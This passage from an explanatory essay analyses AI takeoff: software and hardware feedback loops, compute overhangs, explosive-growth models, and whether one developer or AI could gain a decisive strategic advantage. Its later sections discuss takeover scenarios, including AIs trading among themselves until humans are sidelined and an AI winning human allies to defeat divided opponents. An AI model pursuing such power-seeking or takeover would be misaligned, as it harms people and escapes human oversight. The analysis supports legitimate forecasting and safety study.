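A speed explosion could help create an overhang because faster AI researchers would find efficient software sooner. The extra speed would help most with changes such as new kernels, which often take only seconds or minutes to test, and less with savings that require a new training run.

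Faster generations of hardware also increase the total supply of computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure also reflects improvements in memory and in the connections between chips.

Demand for chips still exceeds supply, so companies use new machines immediately and have none spare. This could change if AI researchers became too numerous to coordinate. If current tools could keep only 50,000 of 20 million AI researchers usefully busy, most of the chips running them would add nothing to research. A better way to organise the work would then have a large effect at once, as in the classic overhang. Companies would probably cut their orders once they noticed that extra chips no longer helped, but chips already ordered would keep arriving for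 months.

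## Can the three together run away where each alone would stall?

Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which can then work on the next chips and software. Two feedback loops connected this way can accelerate even if each would stall alone.

### Two weak loops that add up

Let AI labour, L, be the quality of AI software, A, multiplied by the amount of hardware, H:

L = A × H.

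Suppose AI does all the research on both. In the standard growth equation, software improves at a percentage rate proportional to L^λ / A^β. If L doubles, A can therefore rise by a factor of 2^(λ/β), or 2^r, before the growth rate falls back to where it was. The same holds for hardware, with its own value of r. Call the two values r_S and r_H. Once software and hardware have both risen that far, AI labour has grown by a factor of

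2^(r_S) × 2^(r_H) = 2^(r_S + r_H).

A doubling of labour would have kept growth steady. If r_S + r_H is above 1, labour has more than doubled, so growth accelerates. If the sum is below 1, growth slows. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses the same rule, adding up the r values of all the loops involved and checking whether the total is greater than 1.

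Suppose both values are 0.6 and λ is 1. Each time software improves by 52%, further progress takes twice as much research. If hardware stays fixed, AI labour grows by only 52%, so software then improves 24% more slowly. If hardware also improves by 52%, AI labour grows 2.3-fold, so software and hardware both then improve 15% faster.

| Gain in software | Time with fixed hardware | Time with improving hardware |
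|---|---|---|
| First 52% | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second 52% | 7.9 months | 5.2 months |
| Third 52% | 10.4 months | 4.5 months |
| Fourth 52% | 13.8 months | 4.0 months |
| Ten such gains (64-fold in total) | Over 23 years | Under 3 years |

With improving hardware, the equations reach infinity after almost four years.

Adding the values works only if each loop helps the other as much as it helps itself. Burtsev has a more general test, devised for companies that learn from each other's improvements. He divides the strength of each link in the network by how quickly research gets harder for the receiving company, then uses these ratios to calculate how much a small gain grows on each trip round the network. The network amplifies gains if the result is above 1, which can happen even if no company would reach 1 alone.

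The same test works for software and hardware. If both r values are 0.6 and the links between the loops are k times as strong as the links within them, the result is 0.6 × (1 + k). With k = 1 this is 1.2, as before. With k = 0.5 it is 0.9, and both loops die out. The result reaches 1 only if the links between the loops are at least two-thirds as strong as those within them.

The links could be weaker than the simple model assumes if companies used most of their new chips to serve customers, or if extra AI researchers got in each other's way. The link from hardware to software could also be stronger, because new chips provide compute for experiments as well as for AI researchers.

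### A whole economy of loops

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to the whole economy. They model it as an innovation network, in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. Chip research and software research, for example, help each other. Besides this technological feedback loop, the model includes an economic one, in which AI raises output and people spend part of the extra output on more research. Growth becomes "explosive", meaning faster than exponential, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

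This condition resembles the adding rule but also covers research that AI has only partly automated. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain that whether it is met depends on the share of income that goes to workers today, how quickly research gets harder in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. Using historical estimates of the first two, they find that growth becomes explosive if AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector. At 8%, the long-run growth rate would double.

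A small increase in automation matters so much near the threshold because each gain produces further gains. Suppose each extra dollar of output leads to another 50 cents of output through research and investment. Those 50 cents lead to another 25, and so on, for a total of $2. If each dollar leads to another 90 cents, the total is $10. If it leads to another full dollar, the total has no limit.

Automating hardware research has an especially large effect because its returns have historically diminished much less than those of research in other sectors. Automating one task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one task in producing ordinary goods and services. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, the economy reaches a singularity within six years.

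Davidson and colleagues call the simulation illustrative, and both the six years and the 13% depend on a generous assumption. The simulation combines tasks with a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which a shortage of work that only people can do never caps output. History gives some reason to doubt this. Jones and Tonetti (*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, 2026) estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If all tasks were equally important, a Cobb-Douglas economy would have paid a similarly rising share of its income to the owners of machines. The actual share rose only from 35% to 42%. The task figures are rough, because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT to classify lists of tasks, but the gap is large.

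If the tasks humans still do hold back the rest, each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, and growth trails off. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. How fast automation advances then matters more than whether it has passed 13%.

### Why delays matter more for the pair than for software alone

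Ord's theorem on generation times implies that a model that reaches infinity after six years can't include a minimum time for making a chip or building a factory. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast a simple feedback loop with a fixed delay would grow instead. If r is above 1, the logarithm of software quality eventually grows by a factor of r over each delay.

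Suppose, for simplicity, that software responds quickly and hardware slowly, and that both r values are again 0.6. If a new generation of chips doubles the amount of hardware, software research speeds up, and by the time it has slowed to its old pace, AI labour has grown 5.7-fold (2^2.5, where the exponent is 1/(1 − 0.6)). This larger workforce designs the next generation of chips, and each generation raises the total hardware gain to the power of 0.6/(1 − 0.6), or 1.5.

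| Hardware generation | Total gain in hardware | Total gain in AI labour | Date with one-year cycles | Date with three-year cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2-fold | 5.7-fold | Year 1 | Year 3 |
| Second | 2.8-fold | 13-fold | Year 2 | Year 6 |
| Third | 4.8-fold | 49-fold | Year 3 | Year 9 |
| Fourth | 10-fold | 350-fold | Year 4 | Year 12 |
| Fifth | 33-fold | 6,500-fold | Year 5 | Year 15 |

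The two loops run away in both cases, but only the one-year cycle comes close to a hard takeoff. Burtsev shows that a small gain can multiply by at most the network's reproduction number in each development cycle, however much research a developer does.

If the r values add up to only slightly more than 1, the acceleration could also be too slow to matter for a long time. Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy just above the threshold may take many decades to diverge. Li and colleagues consider a loop that is certain to explode, but whose exact strength is unknown and could be arbitrarily close to the threshold. They find that the average wait for the explosion is infinite, because the weakest versions of the loop take so long.

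### Forethought's odds for each loop

Forethought estimates how likely each of three loops is to sustain accelerating progress once AI has fully automated the work involved.

| Loop | Chance that it is enough by itself | Chance in combination with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves software | about 50% | – |
| AI improves chip technology | about 65% | about 75% |
| AI and robots produce more chips | about 80% | about 90% |

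The 50% for software reflects estimates of r that centre on about 1. For chips, Forethought starts from an estimate that the technology has recently doubled about five times for each doubling of all research inputs. If human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, r for thinking alone is about 3. Better chips also let developers train more capable models, which might double r to 6. Forethought then lowers it to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first. It lowers r somewhat further, though still well above 1, because experts believe that present chip technology is approaching fundamental limits.

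For chip production, the argument is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. This gives an r of about 1 without any new technology, so even small improvements to the robots would push it higher. Raw materials could become harder to extract, but Forethought points out that innovation has historically more than made up for this.

If r_H is as high as 4, chip research could make up for a weak software loop long before AI had automated all of that research. Each share of chip research that AI takes over adds four times that share to the total. If r for software is 0.6, the total passes 1 once AI does more than a tenth of the chip research, provided that the remaining human tasks don't hold back the rest.

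If the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one would be enough by itself would be 1 − (0.5 × 0.35 × 0.2), or 96.5%. Forethought's combined odds are lower because it expects the loops to succeed or fail together to some extent. All three would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to be little use in research.

Forethought's odds also imply at most a 10% chance that software and chip technology would each stall alone but accelerate together, because the two together have a 75% chance of accelerating and chip technology alone has 65%. The same subtraction gives at most 10% for all three loops. On these numbers, acceleration is likely mainly because the hardware loops are strong, and the software loop's largest contribution is to start sooner.

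These are rough judgements about what is technically possible. They leave out regulation and other human obstacles, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower. They also don't account for speed, so a chip production loop that accelerated over 30 years would count as a success.

### What the overhang contributes

A hardware overhang has no r value, because spare chips don't produce more spare chips. It raises the starting amount of AI labour but doesn't change the threshold.

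The burst of progress from a fast loop can still last long enough for a slower loop to start contributing. Suppose that λ is 1 and r for software is 0.6, that software efficiency was tripling every year, and that an overhang suddenly gives a developer ten times as much AI labour. The software loop would eventually fade, but progress would return to its old pace only once software was 32 times as efficient. That would take about 15 months, compared with more than three years at the old pace.

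Fifteen months is long enough to design new chips for existing factories and receive the first of them, since making, packaging and installing them takes perhaps six months. It is too short to build a factory or develop a new manufacturing process. A tenfold overhang could therefore keep a weak software loop going until the next round of chips arrives, but probably not until the next generation of factories is ready.

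### Overhang first, then software, then hardware

The most likely sequence begins when a developer finishes training the first AI that can do all of a researcher's work. The durations below are rough inferences from 2026 lead times.

| Stage | When it starts | Rough duration |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fills its training cluster with copies of the new AI | When training ends | Days or weeks |
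| The copies improve AI software on the same chips | Immediately | Several months to two years |
| AI designs new chips for existing factories | In the first months | Six to nine months per generation |
| AI speeds up new factories and manufacturing processes | In the first year | Two to four years for each |
| Robots build factories and chipmaking machines | When AI can control robots well enough | Years, possibly decades |

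The long lead times for chips make software a more likely second step than the speed explosion in Sotala's 2016 chain.

How much the later stages matter depends on the strength of the software loop. If its r is well above 1, software could approach its limits before the first new factory opens, and the hardware loops would then extend a takeoff that had already happened. If r is very low, the software loop adds little, and progress soon depends on how fast factories can work. The connection between the loops matters most at values of r between these two cases, where software research nearly sustains itself and each new generation of chips can restart it.

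An overhang can also come later in the sequence, if a better way to coordinate AI researchers suddenly makes more of them useful.

### A software loop that fades and resumes

In Forethought's example with an r of 0.7, the first five doublings of software take about ten months, but the next five would take more than three and a half years. Someone who saw this slowdown might reasonably conclude that the intelligence explosion was over.

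Now suppose that new chips triple the developer's hardware at the end of those ten months. Research immediately goes three times as fast, and the next five doublings take about 14 months. If researchers were short of compute for experiments, the new chips would also triple the ceiling on research effort in Whitfill and Wu's model.

Such a clear pause is likely only if chips arrive in large, infrequent deliveries. If a developer's hardware grows steadily, a weak software loop keeps going, and software doubles r/(1 − r) times for each doubling of hardware. If r is 0.7, software doubles 2.3 times, so hardware that doubles every seven months, as the world's stock of AI chips does, would keep software doubling every three months.

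This would be extremely rapid progress at a constant rate. It would accelerate only if AI made the hardware grow faster. Until then, people could slow both by buying fewer chips.

It would also be hard to tell in time whether progress was accelerating. Li and colleagues calculate how many discoveries an observer needs to see to distinguish a steady pace from an accelerating one. With the exponents that Chan and colleagues use and discoveries that each improve software by 10%, the observer needs to see about 29 to have an error rate of 5%. By then, software would be 16 times as good, and about two-thirds of the time until the model reaches infinity would have passed. Real observers would need longer, because the calculation assumes that they see every discovery and already know the starting pace and how strong any acceleration would be.

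### Economists who expect the chain to break

Jones and Tonetti expect automation and new ideas to feed each other, but slowly. In their model, every task is essential, so the tasks that machines do badly (the "weak links") limit the output of the whole economy. If software production became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, American output would rise by only about 2%, roughly the software industry's share of output. If AI did half of all paid human work infinitely well, output would rise by about 18%.

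They simulate the future in two ways. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of automation, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people always have to do some of the essential tasks. In the slower simulation, it makes no visible difference for 75 years whether AI can eventually do every task or only 97% of them.

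The results depend on the past pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti had to get from ChatGPT. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. If the true pace was half of ChatGPT's figure, this minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Jones (2026) similarly argues in a broader essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that growth will accelerate only when AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) summarises the essay as predicting modest effects on growth for a decade or two, even if AI keeps improving very rapidly.

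Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out the feedback loops that AI researchers worry about most. The model has a single stock of ideas that raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. In the model, AI can't improve AI separately from the rest of the economy, companies can't aim their research at the worst bottlenecks despite a strong incentive to do so, and there are no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment. Coey admits that listing such additions is much easier than building a model that contains them.

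The model of Davidson and colleagues includes several of these additions and produces much faster growth. A large part of the difference comes from how fast the loop is already going when it becomes self-sustaining. Jones and Tonetti give a simple approximation for the time until growth becomes infinite:

t = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × g).

Here g is the initial growth rate, and Φ (phi) measures the strength of the whole feedback loop, much as the total of the r values does. In the faster simulation, Φ is 2.06 and the economy starts out growing 4.2% a year, so the formula gives 23 years. The full simulation takes about 40 because the weak links slow it down. For software that triples every year, a loop of the same strength would take about ten months by the formula. A software loop could therefore finish before the economy had accelerated much.

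The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) also thinks that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. He expects economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of a later version of their paper. This is a personal judgement, but it shows how strongly the outcome depends on when automation happens.

Weak links are a much stronger argument against a rapid economic explosion than against a software one, because AI research is mostly digital and has fewer tasks that need manual work, permits or construction crews. The argument becomes strong again when the software loop needs new factories, since chipmaking depends on thousands of suppliers and any of them could be the weak link. A takeoff that begins with software is therefore most likely to stall when it reaches manufacturing.

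A takeoff also doesn't require the whole economy to grow quickly. Jones points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring forward its dangers, because damaging a single link can harm the whole system. An AI that is superhuman only at programming could help someone attack the financial system long before it had much effect on economic growth.

Feedback loops can also end for reasons that their equations leave out. According to Forethought, the world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 three scientists fitted a curve to this kind of acceleration and predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Within a decade of that forecast, population growth had begun to slow, mainly because people chose to have fewer children. People could also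 choose to break an AI loop, for example by refusing to finance more data centres or by limiting how much research AI may do unsupervised.

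## Would the takeoff belong to one AI or one project?

AI could improve enormously in a year without any company getting far ahead, if several companies improved at a similar pace. According to *the polarity problem draft*, which considers whether one AI would dominate, a single winner is likely if the first powerful AI gains power quickly relative to the time before the next one arrives. So the outcome depends on both how fast the leader improves and how long it can keep its gains to itself.

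### Which gains can a developer keep private?

A developer needs both the key software and enough chips to exploit a hardware overhang. Suppose a developer with a tenth of the world's AI chips finds a way to run AI researchers and keeps it secret. It can run copies on all its chips while nobody else can run any. If a rival steals the method, or the developer publishes it, every owner of chips can do the same, and the developer's copies soon make up only a tenth of the total. A small team with the method but no chips would have to rent them, probably from a company that wanted a share of control.

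A speed explosion through hardware is much harder to keep private. Forethought points out that it would depend on chip companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States. A developer must give its chip designs to a manufacturer such as TSMC, which also makes chips for the developer's rivals, and a better manufacturing process helps all of that manufacturer's customers. A rich developer could still buy the first year's output of a new chip. An explosion that needed many more factories would spread power further, and Forethought expects it to favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

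A software intelligence explosion needs none of these partners once the developer has its chips. Forethought therefore thinks power could become concentrated in one country or even one company, most likely in the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute. But the concentration might not last. In one scenario Forethought finds plausible, software progress slows after roughly a 1,000-fold gain. The leader would then need better hardware to go much further, which would give its rivals time to catch up.

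### Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's case for a single leader

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on their shared blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange and a later summary by Sotala. "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement.

Yudkowsky's main argument was that improvements would stay inside the AI that made them. The AI programs of 2008 differed so much in design that one could not use what another had learned. Even two copies of the same program that learned about apples separately would store the knowledge in different internal languages. An AI could therefore change its own code far more easily than it could adapt the change for an AI with a different design, and each improvement would help it make the next.

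He added that this effect gets stronger as a group depends less on outsiders. A software team that buys its chips and electricity can improve only part of what makes it productive. If it could also make its own machines, every gain would feed into the next. In his most extreme example, simulated human minds run a thousand times as fast as people, on computers that their owners can rebuild almost instantly. A country with a one-day lead would then get nearly three years of research done before its rival started. (The book's summary gives a year of research per hour, but at that speed an hour is worth only about six weeks.)

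Bostrom argues that if a takeoff lasts a few weeks and the nearest rival is months behind, the first project finishes before the second begins. If it lasts for years, several projects can be under way at once. In *Superintelligence*, he argued that the leading project might still win a slower takeoff, because its progress would speed up once the AI was doing most of the work of improving itself.

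### Hanson's case against

Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor considering a company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can suddenly take over most industries. He thought the investor should need a lot of convincing, and that a small AI team with the same plan should face the same doubts.

Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without becoming extraordinarily productive. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. A popular programming language improves faster than an obscure one for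 the same reason.

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson also argued that even a huge improvement to one part of a complex device usually improves the whole only slightly. A leader in one technology would therefore find it hard to overtake an economy that relies on thousands of technologies.

According to Hanson, the best competitor's margin is smaller if information leaks, if competitors share standards, or if they need parts or materials from each other. It is larger if success depends on a few crucial design choices, or if each win makes the next more likely. Yudkowsky agreed but added another factor, the speed at which a competitor can turn its output into a better version of itself. He expected this to matter much more for AI than it had for Engelbart.

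Deep learning has since undermined part of each case. Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that nobody could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new AI. Today anyone can download a trained model, and developers train models on the output of their rivals' models. Hanson expected that people would have to enter a great deal of knowledge by hand before AI could learn well on its own, but language models learned mostly from raw text. Companies now keep improvements to themselves mainly through secrecy, which is a weaker barrier than incompatible designs because a thief or a departing employee can leak the secrets.

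### AIs that trade with each other

J. Storrs Hall, an AI researcher, argued in his 2008 paper *Engineering Utopia* that an AI would do better to trade than to improve itself alone. Sotala (2017) explains in *Disjunctive AI scenarios* that while one AI works on its own software, the rest of the economy is improving AI software too, so the AI should specialise in what it does best and buy the other improvements.

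For example, suppose one developer has a tenth of the world's AI researchers and works alone, while everyone else shares their results with one another. The others have nine times as much research labour. They advance nine times as fast if progress is proportional to labour, and three times as fast if it is proportional to the square root of labour. This advantage disappears if the others also keep their work secret. It also shrinks if the lone developer can read everyone else's papers without publishing its own.

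Hall did not think trade would make a takeoff slow. AIs that think much faster than people would prefer to deal with each other. For an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, waiting an hour for human work would feel like six weeks. Hall imagined a community of AIs growing from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, which happens to match the recent growth of the world's stock of AI chips.

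Sotala uses this argument to describe a collective takeoff. At first the AIs trade with people because they need human goods and know-how. As their community grows, they trade more and more among themselves, until they have little use for people. *Human-AGI Integration and Trade* likewise predicts that trade with humans will end once AIs can build better computers than people can.

The writer Magnus Vinding, whom Sotala quotes, thinks AIs would need people for much longer, because much of the knowledge an economy depends on, such as how to work the controls of an oil rig, exists only in people's heads and habits. Sotala replies that such knowledge is mostly pattern recognition, at which AI is getting very good, and that companies will install sensors to collect the data. A commenter on his post objects that manufacturing and transport would still be slow, perhaps slow enough to stretch a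 takeoff over decades.

A collective takeoff would not necessarily be safer for people. Yudkowsky argued that even if AIs shared every improvement with each other, they could not install those improvements in human brains. In such an economy, he wrote, humans would be "like a country that no one can invest in". AIs could therefore leave humanity behind even though competition would stop any one of them from dominating the others.

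A single company could also contain much of the trade that Hall described. If it ran 20 million copies of its model, it could train them in different specialities and let them share results freely. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2008 that AIs with a common design might be able to do this. The company would then have many of the benefits of a large research community without helping its rivals. This would be an individual takeoff in the sense that one company owned all the copies, although no single copy would be in charge.

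### What is a three-month lead worth?

AI software has recently become about three times as efficient each year. At that pace, a developer with a three-month lead has software 32% more efficient than its follower's (3^0.25). If the leader then starts to progress ten times as fast, it makes two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace before the follower reaches the point where the leader sped up. By then, the leader's software is about 16 times as efficient as the follower's (3^2.5). The table shows the same calculation for other lags.

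| Follower's lag | Leader's advantage at today's pace | Leader's advantage at ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2% | 23% |
| 1 month | 10% | 2.5-fold |
| 3 months | 32% | 16-fold |
| 6 months | 73% | about 240-fold |

In the simplest growth model, a follower with a third more chips could make up for a three-month lag at today's pace. If progress were ten times faster, a three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace, roughly the gap between GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and the leading models of late 2026. The follower would then need 16 times as many chips.

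The advantage stays at 16-fold if both developers go on at the same faster pace, but it grows if progress keeps accelerating. In Chan and colleagues' example of an intelligence explosion, the leader's software is

(1 + 3/m)^2.56

times as good as that of a follower three months behind, where m is the number of months before the equation reaches infinity. At the start, about 19 months before that point, the ratio is only 1.5. When the leader's progress has become ten times as fast, it is about 11. With one month left it is 35, even though the follower is still exactly three months behind.

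These figures assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If the follower can copy each new method within a week, the leader's advantage at ten times the pace is only 23%. Stealing the trained model would close most of the software gap immediately, if the thief had enough chips to run it. Preventing leaks therefore becomes far more valuable as progress speeds up.

### How close are developers in late 2026?

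The leading developers appear to be only weeks apart. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis put a Google model first in its overall ranking. Less than three weeks later, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Even if software improved ten times faster than it does today, a developer with a three-week lead would have software less than twice as good as its nearest rival's.

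However, rankings include only the models that outsiders can test. A developer whose AI could do all of its research would have good reason to keep the model private, and rivals might not know how far behind they were.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Estimates of the gap depend on how researchers measure it:

- Epoch AI's *open weights vs closed weights models* gives an average of three months on its capability index, a difference about as large as that between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.
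- Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), also found a gap of about three months for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and six for the best American one.
- *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten on tests whose questions are private.
- Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the gap at 6 to 18 months throughout the history of these models.

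The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train their models on the questions. If progress were ten times faster than today, a nine-month gap would amount to a nearly 4,000-fold advantage. Open-weight models would therefore do little to restrain a leader that had already accelerated, but they do ensure that many organisations start from a fairly recent model.

Methods have spread between AI projects within months. According to SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up*, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, the following January. Four months is a short lag today, but if progress were ten times faster, the leader could make more than three years' worth of progress at today's pace in that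 time.

Some advantages may be harder to copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training those models directly on user feedback. A company with more users would get more feedback, improve its models faster and attract more users. This is the kind of cumulative advantage on Hanson's list.

A few companies control much of the compute, but they are fairly evenly matched. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) lists planned capital spending for the year of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Not all of this money pays for AI chips. The largest budget is only about one and a half times the smallest, but at today's pace of progress, a difference of that size matters more than a three-month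 software lead. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from companies like these, so the developer with the best software may not control the chips that software runs on.

On this evidence, no developer in late 2026 has a large enough lead to become the single winner unless progress becomes far more than ten times as fast. A single winner could still emerge if a developer automated its research months before the others and kept the resulting model secret. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that a company can hoard its ideas, and rivals may have only months or a few years to get hold of them. But he also lists reasons why a lead might shrink. A company that doesn't sell its innovations loses income, and spies, hackers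 or departing staff may take them anyway.

### Why a lead is not yet a decisive advantage

Bostrom calls an advantage large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. Grace (2014) led an online discussion, *Superintelligence 7*, about how hard it would be to get one. In that discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A 1,000-fold gain would still leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

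Today's developers start from a much higher level of spending. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, so it would need only a 250-fold gain to match Christiano's 10,000-fold one. At ten times today's pace, its software would improve that much in about six months. Its AI would then do 250 times as much research on the same chips, but without a matching increase in the company's factories, power stations or soldiers.

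Another participant in the discussion objected that a project doesn't need to outproduce the world if it can defeat the world's armies or steal what others produce. A few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires in the sixteenth century. They had much help from epidemics and from local people who wanted to overthrow their rulers, but Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find human allies too. A fairly small advantage might therefore be enough against divided opponents.

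The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 is the closest modern comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* treats it as a decisive advantage that the United States chose not to use. A participant in Grace's discussion doubted that it was decisive, because the United States had only a few bombs at first and the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its army and industry to Germany. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within the project would have found it very hard to do so. An AI company would face the same difficulty if its government took control of its work.

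Rivals may also act before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. Hanson pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and others noticed it after one, they would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is hard but not unheard of. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race for a decisive military advantage would increase the risk of war between great powers. If a country believes its rival is about to gain permanent control, it has a strong reason to attack while it still can.
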